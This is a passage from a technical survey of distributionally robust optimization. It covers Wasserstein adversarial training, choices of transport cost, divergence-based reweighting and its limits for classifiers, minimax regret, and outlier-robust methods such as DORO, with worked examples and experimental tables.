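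The slow rates apply to the hardest distributions for each n. Duchi and Namkoong show that for a fixed distribution satisfying smoothness and uniqueness conditions, the robust parameters converge at the rate 1/√n for every k > 1, and they derive confidence intervals. In some problems, robustness does not change the optimal parameters. For example, if a linear regression model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters minimize the worst-case loss at every radius, and robustness only makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

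An experiment on digit recognition shows how extra data can help. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with a small share replaced by typed digits, and tested them on typed digits. The robust classifier used a chi-square radius of 50.

| Typed digits in training | Error of ERM | Error of robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
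| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the training set contained no typed digits, the adversary could not give them more weight, and the robust classifier gained only 0.6 points overall. Its error on typed sixes rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. Including sixty typed images, six of each digit, was enough to reverse the result on sixes, with an error of 14.3% under robust training and 21.1% under ERM.

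## 2017 onward: choosing the transport cost for neural networks

When the training data contained no typed digits, reweighting barely helped. A Wasserstein adversary can change the images themselves. But the exact solutions from 2015 need a loss with a simple shape, and a deep network's loss is too irregular. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) made the approach usable for deep networks by giving up direct control of the radius.

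### A fixed price in place of a fixed radius

In the dual form of the Wasserstein problem, the best price on transport depends on the radius. Sinha and colleagues choose the price in advance, call it γ, and solve

min over θ of (1/n) · [φ(z₁) + … + φ(zₙ)]

where φ(zᵢ) = max over z of ℓ(θ, z) − γc(zᵢ, z)

Training repeats two steps:

- Pick a training example and change it by gradient ascent on the loss minus γ times the transport cost, starting from the original.
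- Update the model with an ordinary gradient step on the changed example.

The second step can ignore how the changed example depends on θ, because a tiny shift in z at a maximum has no first-order effect on the quantity being maximized. The gradient of φ is therefore the gradient of the loss at the changed example. Training now determines the radius, which equals the average transport cost of the adversary's changes and shrinks as γ grows.

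Gradient ascent reliably finds the worst change only if the function it climbs has a single peak. Suppose the cost is half the squared distance, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upward by at most L, and subtracting γ times the cost adds a downward curvature of γ. If γ exceeds L, the difference is concave and has one peak.

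For a linear classifier with one feature x and weight 3, the loss on a positive example is log(1 + e^(−3x)), and the Lipschitz constant of its gradient, L, is 9/4 = 2.25. Suppose the example starts at x = 1.2. With a multiplier of 3 on the transport cost, the loss minus the weighted cost has a single peak, at 1.17. With a multiplier of 1, it has two peaks. Gradient ascent from 1.2 stops at the lower one, at 1.09, where the value is 0.03. The higher peak is across the decision boundary at −1.79, where the value is 0.90, so the learner trains on a harmless change and misses one that causes a misclassification.

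The argument fails for networks with ReLU activations, max(0, s), because the gradient jumps at each kink, so no finite L exists. For example, two ReLUs can produce |x|, and |x| − γx²/2 has peaks at both 1/γ and −1/γ however large γ is. Building on earlier work, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst change within a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks. They recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). With a smooth loss and a large enough γ, their algorithm approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For convex losses and affine decision rules, the algorithms in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang, 2018) need about as many samples and iterations as the non-robust version.

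Each iteration still takes more computation than in ERM. Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps per example, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, as it does with other forms of adversarial training.

### The certificate

Sinha and colleagues extended the dual form's upper bound from the training data to P. With high probability, for all models, prices and radii at once,

worst-case loss around P ≤ γρ + average of φ(zᵢ) + an error term of order 1/√n

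Suppose γ is 5 and the adversary raises the average training loss to 0.50 at an average transport cost of 0.02. The average of φ is then 0.50 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.40. Without the error term, the certificate is 0.50 at radius 0.02 and 0.65 at radius 0.05. The certificate at radius 0.02 is exact for the training data, because the changed examples form a distribution at that radius with an average loss of 0.50.

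The error term grows with the complexity of the model class. Sinha and colleagues concede that it can be prohibitively large for deep networks, and they left it out of their plots. A practitioner can avoid it by computing the bound around a labelled test set, which limits the loss on distributions near those test examples. Both versions of the bound require finding the global maximum of the inner problem for every example. In the main experiment, on the MNIST handwritten digits, the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training data. With half the transport penalty, it was not concave for over 10% of the data, and the method became a heuristic.

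### Attacks and a change of physics

On MNIST, every method that Sinha and colleagues compared had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Under attack, their method matched or outperformed the other forms of adversarial training when the changes to the images were too small to notice, but did worse when the changes were large. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The method raised accuracy under a strong suite of attacks from 0.2% to 48.9%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 93.1% to 90.1%.

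Sinha and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps. During training, the adversary disturbed the state that followed each action. The test changed the physics instead, doubling the pole's mass, halving its length or making gravity five times as strong:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
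| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

This is better evidence about distribution shift than the attacks are, because nobody designed the new physics to exploit the model. The two agents also performed equally well in the original environment, so the gain appears only in the changed environments.

### A limit on each example or on the average

The usual form of adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives every example the same limit ε and minimizes

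average over i of [max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, zᵢ + u)]

where u changes the input and leaves the label alone. This is also a DRO problem. Its uncertainty set is a ball in the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which measures the farthest that any probability has to move. A ball in the 2-Wasserstein distance limits the root-mean-square movement, so the adversary can save on some examples and spend more on others.

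Suppose an attacker must move four correctly classified images by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 to make the model misclassify them. If each image can move at most 0.5, the attacker succeeds on two. A 2-Wasserstein radius of 0.5 instead limits the total squared distance to 4 × 0.5² = 1. The first three moves use 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.84, so the attacker succeeds on three.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, measured this difference on leading robust classifiers for CIFAR-10. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value, average accuracy was 57.7% when the limit applied to each image separately and 45.5% when the attacker could share the budget across images. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the corresponding figures were 75.8% and 61.7%. To be effective, the shared-budget attack had to ignore images that the model already misclassified.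 A standard attack loss kept using budget on those images and left accuracy at 79.0% under the 8/255 limit, greatly overstating the networks' robustness.

A stronger adversary is not always more realistic. A limit on each image suits an attacker who must keep every altered image inconspicuous. A budget shared across examples suits changes that affect them unequally, such as fog that hides some streets but not others.

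### Costs that forbid some changes

The transport cost determines which changes to the data have a low cost, and therefore which shifts the model is trained to handle. Sinha and colleagues keep labels fixed by assigning an infinite cost to changing them, as in the norm-penalty result for logistic regression. The modeller must then assume that the original label stays correct after the input changes, which is reasonable for a slightly altered digit but wrong once a 3 has become an 8.

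An infinite cost can also protect part of the input, such as everything outside a small region of an image. The adversary can then alter only that region, as someone with a sticker might, but the modeller has to know where the sticker will go. Costs can be asymmetric too. Guo, Hong and Yang (2017), in *Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein*, proposed a cost that can differ between the two directions of a move, which would suit changes like wear that mostly happen in one direction.

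### Distance in a network's feature space

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so brightening all of them by 0.2 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3072 × 0.2, or about 11. That is 22 times the standard attack limit of 0.5, although the picture is still easy to recognize. Within that limit, an adversary can brighten the whole image by only 0.009, but a chosen pattern of the same size makes an ordinary classifier mislabel the image almost every time.

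In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) instead measured distance between outputs of the network's last hidden layer. If g(x) is that layer's output for input x, the cost of turning x into x′ is ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖², again with an infinite cost for label changes. Large pixel changes, such as adding colour to a grey image, therefore have a low cost if they barely change g(x).

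After a period of ordinary training, their procedure changes a sample of images by gradient ascent, adds the results to the dataset and resumes training. Later rounds start from images that earlier rounds changed, so small changes can add up to a large one. Because nobody knows how far the deployment data will be from the training data, Volpi and colleagues train several models with different penalties for moving images and, for each test image, use the most confident model. With training data from a single source, this approach improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of digit images and on street scenes in other seasons and weather.

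The transport cost is useful only if the network's features already follow meaning fairly well. If a network identifies cows by the grass behind them, replacing the grass with sand changes its features a great deal, so the cost treats this harmless change as a large one. A change that leaves the features exactly as they were has zero transport cost, but it also leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't help the adversary. Volpi and colleagues cite evidence that the features of large networks typically follow meaning fairly well. Their procedure also has one safeguard, since the added images stay in the dataset while the features continue to change.

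### Costs learned from data

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, learned the cost from labelled examples. They used the squared distance

(x − x′)ᵀ Λ (x − x′)

and chose the matrix Λ to keep nearby examples with the same label close together and examples with different labels far apart. Directions that say little about the label become cheap, and informative ones become expensive. The adversary can then vary irrelevant details widely, which discourages the model from relying on them. Across several datasets, Blanchet and colleagues report consistently better performance than standard methods. A follow-up, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), applied robust optimization to the learning of the cost itself.

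This method needs labels and a rule for pairing examples, but no knowledge of deployment. That is convenient when the concern is sampling error, but it is a weakness under a real shift, because a feature that is informative in training can be useless later. If a hospital's logo predicts disease in the training X-rays, the method learns a high transport cost for changing the logo, even if it is useless in deployment.

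### Two features, two classifiers

A small example shows how much the transport cost matters. Let x₁ describe an animal's shape and x₂ its background. Every positive training example is at (1, 2) and every negative one is at (−1, −2), so both features predict the label, but the background has a wider margin. The classifier is linear with weights (w₁, w₂), and the adversary cannot change labels.

Under Euclidean distance, the worst-case logistic loss is

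log(1 + e^(−(w₁ + 2w₂))) + ρ√(w₁² + w₂²)

For a given penalty, the loss is lowest when w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the classifier relies mainly on the background. Now suppose the modeller expects backgrounds to change and counts a four-unit change in x₂ as only one unit of distance. The distance becomes √(Δ₁² + (Δ₂/4)²), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two features, and the penalty becomes ρ√(w₁² + 16w₂²). The best ratio of w₁ to w₂ is now 8 to 1.

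Suppose the backgrounds are reversed in deployment, so that positive examples lie at (1, −2) and negative ones at (−1, 2). The first classifier gives a positive example a score proportional to 1 − 4 = −3 and gets every case wrong. The second gives it a score proportional to 8 − 2 = 6 and gets every case right. The radius affects only the length of the weight vector, so the results are the same at any radius below 0.55, and tuning the radius while keeping the Euclidean cost could not repair the first classifier.

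The learned transport cost makes the problem worse here. If both features have the same small amount of noise and the matrix Λ scales them separately, the learning rule puts all of Λ's weight on the background, because the background separates the classes better than shape does. Changing the shape then has zero transport cost, so the robust classifier has to ignore shape entirely and fails when the backgrounds are reversed.

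To assign unstable features a low transport cost, the modeller has to know which features are unstable. In this example a rough idea is enough, because lowering the background's transport cost by any factor greater than two gives the right answer. Data from several hospitals or regions can help identify unstable features if their relation to the label differs between places. The features also need their own coordinates, which they have in a table of patient records but not in a photograph, where no single pixel represents the background.

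### When the guarantees run out

A large transport penalty makes the adversary's problem tractable by keeping its changes to the examples small. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that L is very hard to bound for a real network, and that a penalty large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the changed examples so close to the originals that training approaches ERM. A useful adversary needs a much smaller penalty, for which concavity is no longer guaranteed.

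Approximations that assume small changes have a similar limitation. Bai and colleagues used the gradient of the loss to estimate how much accuracy a network keeps under attack. This took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds for 100 images, compared with 175 seconds or more for a standard suite of attacks. The estimate is a lower bound only as the radius goes to zero, and at the common radius of 8/255 it exceeded the measured value for some networks. They also proposed two training methods based on the same approximation but did not test them.

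### Transport maps

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried to strengthen the adversary when the transport penalty is small by treating all its changes as one transport map. With squared distance as the cost, the best map is cyclically monotone, meaning that no exchange of destinations among the examples can lower the total cost. Running ascent separately on each example often violates this property. In one of their examples, two points starting at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), at a total squared distance of 36.6. Exchanging the destinations produces the same changed data at a total of 28.0, so the adversary used more transport cost than necessary.

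Their first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, lets each example in a batch move to the best destination that any of them has found, then resumes the ascent. In the one-feature example above, the ascent from 1.2 got stuck at 1.09 with a penalty weight of 1. A second positive example at 1.0 moves to −1.99, and the first can then jump to the same place, where its value is 0.88 instead of 0.03. Under suitable conditions, the method comes arbitrarily close to the best map as the batch grows, for any penalty weight, but this guarantee is weak for images because they have thousands of dimensions.

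The second remedy trains a separate network to produce the changes. The network computes a convex function and uses its gradient as the map, which guarantees cyclical monotonicity. (Adversaries that generate new data are a later development of the idea of a second model.)

On CIFAR-10, the attacks had a Euclidean limit of 0.5. The last two columns show accuracy on newly collected photographs, from a test set called CIFAR-10.1, and average accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions:

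| Training method | Unaltered | Under attack | New photographs | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| Penalty, separate ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| Fixed limit per image | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Convex-network map | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

Both remedies clearly improve on separate ascent but take about three times as long to run. On new photographs, ERM beats every robust method by at least 4.5 percentage points, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues present these results as evidence of genuine generalization. On corrupted images, the new methods are slightly ahead of ERM on average, leading by about six points at the highest severity and trailing by about two at the lowest. All the robust methods used pixel distance as the transport cost, and a stronger search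 for the worst change under that distance does not prepare a model for photographs that differ in other ways.

The control experiment used a more meaningful cost. The adversary changed the mass and length of the pole in the cart task directly, and the cost measured each change relative to the range seen in training. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, at one setting of the penalty:

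| Training method | Original | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Penalty, separate ascent | 255 | 239 | 220 | 218 |
| Multi-start ascent | 641 | 489 | 422 | 382 |
| Convex-network map | 774 | 656 | 468 | 401 |

The three harder environments lie outside the training range, and the adversary never changed gravity. But the ERM agent kept the pole up for only 186 steps even in the original environment, so much of the gain comes from learning the task better.

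## 2018 onward: why divergence balls can be too pessimistic for classifiers and sensitive to outliers

Practitioners train most classifiers on a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, but judge them by their error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that if one classifier has a lower error rate than another on P, it also has a lower error rate on the worst distribution in any f-divergence set, unless the adversary can force an error rate of 1. The reweighting adversary therefore doesn't change which of the two a practitioner should prefer.

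### Why the ranking stays the same

The error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The adversary's weight on an example depends only on its loss, so here it chooses just two weights, one for all the errors and one for all the correct predictions. Suppose a classifier has error rate e and the adversary raises it to E. The density ratio is then E/e on the errors and (1 − E)/(1 − e) on everything else, and the chi-square divergence is (E − e)²/(2e(1 − e)). Setting this equal to the radius ρ gives the worst-case error

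E = e + √(2ρe(1 − e))

At radius 0.5, an error rate of 0.1 becomes 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and an error rate of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 1, when the ordinary error is 0.5. For less accurate classifiers, the adversary can put all the weight on errors, so the worst-case error stays at 1.

The theorem covers every f-divergence, and it holds for the training sample as well as for P. Using the worst-case error to choose the strength of regularization, for example, leads to the same choice as using the ordinary error rate.

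The divergence ball is too pessimistic because it contains, for every classifier, a distribution concentrated on that classifier's own mistakes. Most real shifts don't depend on the classifier. The same change in a population's age mix can hurt one classifier far more than another with the same error rate.

### Training on a surrogate loss

The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods need a smooth substitute, or surrogate. Hu and colleagues first studied robust training with surrogates in an idealized case, where the learner knows P exactly and can choose any function. They assumed that f is differentiable and that the surrogate belongs to a class that includes the logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses. Under these assumptions, robust training has a solution that predicts the most probable label under P for every input, as ERM does.

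Suppose an input's label is positive 70% of the time. If the model's score is zero, both labels have the same loss, so the adversary gives examples of both labels the same weight. Raising the score then lowers the loss in 70% of cases and increases it in 30%, so the model learns to predict positive, as it would without an adversary.

The adversary does change the model's confidence. With a KL penalty at temperature 1, it weights each example by e^ℓ, where ℓ is the example's loss, and robust training minimizes the average of e^ℓ. For the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, that is the average of 1 + e^(−m). Robust logistic regression at this temperature is therefore ordinary training with the exponential loss e^(−m). For the input above, ERM gives the positive label a probability of 70%, and the robust model gives it 60%.

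Another theorem extends this to finite data and to any model with a single real-valued output, including neural networks. A surrogate is steeper than ℓ if its slope is h(ℓ) times the slope of ℓ, where h is non-negative and never decreases as the loss grows. Every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss, because the adversary's weights act as h. Under a mild condition, which always holds for KL sets, a steeper version of a standard convex surrogate is still a valid surrogate for the error rate on the training distribution.

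A steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers. Moving from an example on the decision boundary to a mislabelled one at margin −5 roughly doubles the slope of the logistic loss but multiplies the slope of the exponential loss by 148.

The conclusion is more favourable for regression, because practitioners usually train and evaluate with the same loss. The steeper loss can then make a model more robust under that loss, provided the data contain no gross outliers.

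These results are consistent with the experiment on typed digits, where a chi-square set reduced errors on a rare kind of image. If the model cannot represent every function, changing the surrogate changes which errors it makes, which may lower the error rate under a particular shift. The theorems rule out only a better guarantee for the error rate over the whole uncertainty set.

### Letting only the class proportions change

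Hu and colleagues proposed giving the adversary less freedom. The modeller sorts the training data into categories, and the adversary may change the proportions of the categories but not the distribution within each. The categories can be class labels, finer subtypes of a class, or the times and places where people collected the data. For a chi-square set that is not too large, the worst-case error is

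overall error + √(2ρ · variance of the error rate across categories)

where each category counts in proportion to its share of the data.

This can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 90% of the data belong to a common class and 10% to a rare one. Classifier A has an error rate of 5% on the common class and 55% on the rare one, or 10% overall. Classifier B has an error rate of 12% on both. If the adversary can reweight individual examples at radius 0.5, the worst-case errors are 40% for A and 44% for B. If it can change only the class proportions, they are 25% for A and 12% for B.

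Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets and 50 random splits of each, using a KL radius of 0.5 for training and evaluation. Five of the datasets show the range of results. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict income. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Full KL set | Class proportions only | Error after worst class reweighting: ERM | Full KL set | Class proportions only |
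|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

On Adult, the class-proportion adversary cut the reweighted error by more than a third and raised the ordinary error by 3.4 percentage points. Under class reweighting, it beat ERM on all eight datasets except Satimage. The increase in ordinary error ranged from zero on Phishing to 11 points on Blood, which is a large sacrifice if the class proportions stay the same.

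On all eight datasets, classifiers trained against the full KL set had higher ordinary error than those trained with ERM. By the ranking theorem, their worst-case error was therefore no lower than ERM's, even over that set. Each method did best on the surrogate objective it minimized, so poor optimization does not explain the result.

The evaluation favours the restricted adversary because it uses the same categories and radius as training. It shows that the method protects against a shift when the modeller has correctly guessed its form. Hu and colleagues did not compare their method with fixed class weights, which would need no more information.

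### Models that fit every training example

Large neural networks create another problem because they can fit all of their training data. If every training loss is 0.001, the average is 0.001 under any weights, so the adversary cannot raise it by reweighting the examples. Such a model may still do badly on a rare group in deployment, but its training losses no longer show this.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* whether the weights might still steer training towards a better solution. Their analysis covers any method that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. These methods include fixed weights for rare groups and the usual algorithms for f-divergence sets.

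In a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters θ, so θ can move only in directions that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable in this way fits every label. The example weights affect the path θ takes and how fast it converges, but not the solution it converges to.

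For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and −1, and start from zero. The final parameters must have the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1, b = −1 and θ = (1, −1, 0). The weights appear in neither equation. Other parameters also fit the data, such as (2, 0, −1), but gradient descent from zero never reaches them.

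Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Training converged to the same parameters with ERM, with weights that balance the two digits, and with an adversary that reweights the digits.

For classification with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin, again regardless of the weights. For regression, the result also extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Their predictions approach those of ERM as the width grows, provided each example's weight converges to a positive number.

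Regularization can make the weights matter only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues show that if a wide regularized network still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most an amount of order √ε.

The theorems assume training continues to convergence, and practical networks are not infinitely wide. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early lets reweighting beat ERM on some easy tasks. The result also does not apply to a Wasserstein adversary that moves the examples, because the model then has to fit different data.

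One proposed remedy is to change the loss. Under the logistic loss, giving a well-classified example ten times the weight has nearly the same effect as subtracting log 10, or about 2.3, from its margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss instead falls like 1/m, where m is the margin, a tenfold weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by ten, which matters however large the margin is. Other remedies include requiring larger margins on small groups, collecting more data, and starting from a pretrained model.

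### Regret when some labels are noisier

If the labels are too noisy for any available model to predict well, a large loss may not indicate a poor model. The worst-case objective then concentrates on the noisiest distribution in the set, even if the loss there cannot be reduced. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed minimizing the largest regret instead. A model's regret on a distribution is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could reach on that distribution.

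Their example asks for a single number that predicts an outcome with small squared error. Under one distribution the outcome is always 0.1. Under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner can choose 0.3 or 0.6:

| Prediction | Loss, constant outcome | Loss, noisy outcome | Regret, constant outcome | Regret, noisy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

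DRO picks the prediction 0.6 because its largest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the prediction 0.3. But 0.25 of the loss on the noisy outcome is unavoidable, and choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers that loss by 0.03 while raising the loss on the constant outcome by 0.21. The largest regret is therefore 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so the regret criterion picks 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which regret does worse than DRO. Suppose the first of three models has losses of 0 and 1 on two distributions, the second has 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has 0.51 and 0.4. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so the regret criterion picks the second model. DRO picks the third, whose loss is 0.01 higher than the second model's on the first distribution but 0.5 lower on the second. The regret criterion picks the worse model because it judges losses on the first distribution against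 those of the first model, which has a loss of 1 on the second.

Regret is also easier to estimate, because subtracting two models' losses on the same examples cancels much of the noise. If every density ratio is at most B, the trained model's largest regret exceeds the best achievable value by order B/√n. With squared loss and a convex class of models, this excess shrinks to order B/n if some model has almost no regret on every distribution. Agarwal and Zhang show that DRO on the worst-case loss cannot in general converge faster than 1/√n, even under these conditions. Researchers in reinforcement learning had earlier subtracted unavoidable noise for a similar reason.

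The algorithm needs a finite list of possible reweightings. It finds the best model for each one, then alternates between fitting a model to a mixture of the reweighted datasets and shifting the mixture towards the datasets on which that model has high regret. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the list.

Regret removes only the loss that no available model can avoid. A network flexible enough to memorize a wrong label can avoid the loss on that training example, so that loss still counts in full towards regret. Once the network has memorized every label, its regret on the training data is zero however the adversary weights the examples, so the adversary again has no influence.

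### Outliers in the training data

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO* (short for distributional and outlier robust optimization), tested how much wrong labels and other outliers harm reweighting methods. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. On the original data, small networks trained with CVaR or a chi-square set were less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst of four demographic groups. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training, even though the robust loss fell steadily on both training and test data. This suggests that the optimizer was working but the objective was a poor guide to accuracy.

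Zhai and colleagues then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the 4,049 remaining examples, both robust methods became stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM's performance hardly dropped, but both robust methods again became unstable and much less accurate.

The label-flip test is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew that the labels they had flipped were wrong. Removing the examples with the highest losses also removes hard but correctly labeled ones, so the improvement alone does not show that the removed examples were outliers.

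### Trimming before reweighting

DORO removes the most suspicious examples before the adversary acts. It assumes that the training distribution is a mixture of 1 − ε clean data and ε arbitrary outliers. For each batch of data, the algorithm

- sorts the examples by their current loss and sets aside the fraction ε with the highest losses;
- finds the threshold η that minimizes the dual form of the robust objective on the rest;
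- takes a gradient step on the resulting loss.

For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2, CVaR with α = 0.5 is 0.64. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm sets aside the example with loss 1.2, and the average loss over the worst half of the rest is 0.25. An example set aside in one batch can return in a later one if its loss falls.

Trimming by loss, like reweighting by loss, does not distinguish a wrong label from a correctly labelled patient in a rare group. If the loss of 1.2 belongs to such a patient, DORO excludes a patient the adversary was supposed to protect. The method relies on outliers having higher losses than the rare groups.

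Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest DORO objective is nearly optimal for the clean distribution. If the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the model's excess worst-case loss is of order ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for a chi-square set. No method can improve on these rates in general. CVaR does better because it caps the weight of each example.

They also bound the loss of the worst group on clean data by the larger of three times the DORO loss and

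(3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε))

where α is the share of the smallest group and σ² bounds the average squared loss. This is weak for realistic values. In logistic regression, a model that gives both labels even odds has a loss of 0.69 on every example, so σ is at least 0.69. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is then at least 2.1, three times the loss of guessing.

### Results on faces and comments

The experiments are more encouraging. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. CivilComments asks a model to detect toxic comments. Each has 16 overlapping groups. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

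| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, plain CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over ERM but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Trimming raised worst-group accuracy by almost six more points. For the chi-square set, trimming made little difference, and the confidence intervals overlap.

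The training algorithms did not use group labels, but the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the robustness settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. This choice matters because worst-group accuracy varied widely during training, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for CVaR and 17 with trimming. Zhai and colleagues tried selecting models without group labels, for example by the lowest CVaR loss, and found no satisfactory method. Someone who doesn't know the groups should therefore expect lower worst-group accuracy than the table shows.

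The best settings on CelebA also don't meet the conditions of the guarantee for the smallest group, so the guarantee doesn't explain DORO's gain there. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so bounding its loss by CVaR requires an α of at most 0.008. With ε = 0.01, DORO worked best at α = 0.25. At that setting the adversary can raise the group's share to only about 3%, and the 1% of the data that DORO trims could include the entire group.

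### Separating contamination from shift

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a method should handle contamination of the training data separately from deployment shift. One alternative is to enlarge a Wasserstein set around the contaminated data until it contains the clean distribution. They show that as the allowed shift goes to zero, the adversary in this enlarged set discards the fraction ε of the data with the lowest losses. In the five-loss example with ε = 0.2, it discards the loss of 0.1, which raises the average from 0.40 to 0.475. Discarding the loss of 1.2 would lower the average to 0.20.

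DORO does separate the two problems, but Li and colleagues criticize its algorithm. Zhai and colleagues proved guarantees only for the exact minimizer of the DORO objective and gave no bound on the batch procedure's error or running time. The guarantees also do not reduce to standard results on learning with outliers when the allowed shift is zero.

Li and colleagues replace the divergence set with a Wasserstein set whose adversary can move inputs but not change labels. Their method covers only linear predictors with convex losses whose slope is at most ζ, such as the logistic and hinge losses. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus a norm penalty, so no adversary amplifies the outliers. The method must still minimize this loss when someone has inspected all the examples and replaced a fraction ε of them.

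The algorithm repeatedly needs an average of the training inputs, each multiplied by a bounded coefficient. A few extreme inputs could ruin an ordinary average, so the algorithm finds the direction in which the weighted inputs vary most, reduces the influence of the points farthest out in that direction, and repeats. A wrong label on an ordinary input needs no special treatment because the bounded slope of the loss limits the label's effect.

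With high probability, the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most an amount of order

‖w*‖ · σζ√ε

where w* is the best weight vector and σ² limits the variance of the clean inputs in any direction. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, where d is the number of features. Reducing contamination from 4% to 1% halves the error bound.

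This guarantee is much stronger than DORO's, but it addresses a different problem. DORO was meant to protect against growth in a rare group's share of the population, while a norm penalty protects against small changes in the inputs and does nothing specific for such a group. The method also does not cover neural networks.

### Survival models

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) also focuses on rare groups and extends trimming to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model compares each patient who dies with all the patients still under observation at that time. One patient's weight therefore affects many terms of the loss, and sorting patients by individual loss no longer identifies the worst distribution.

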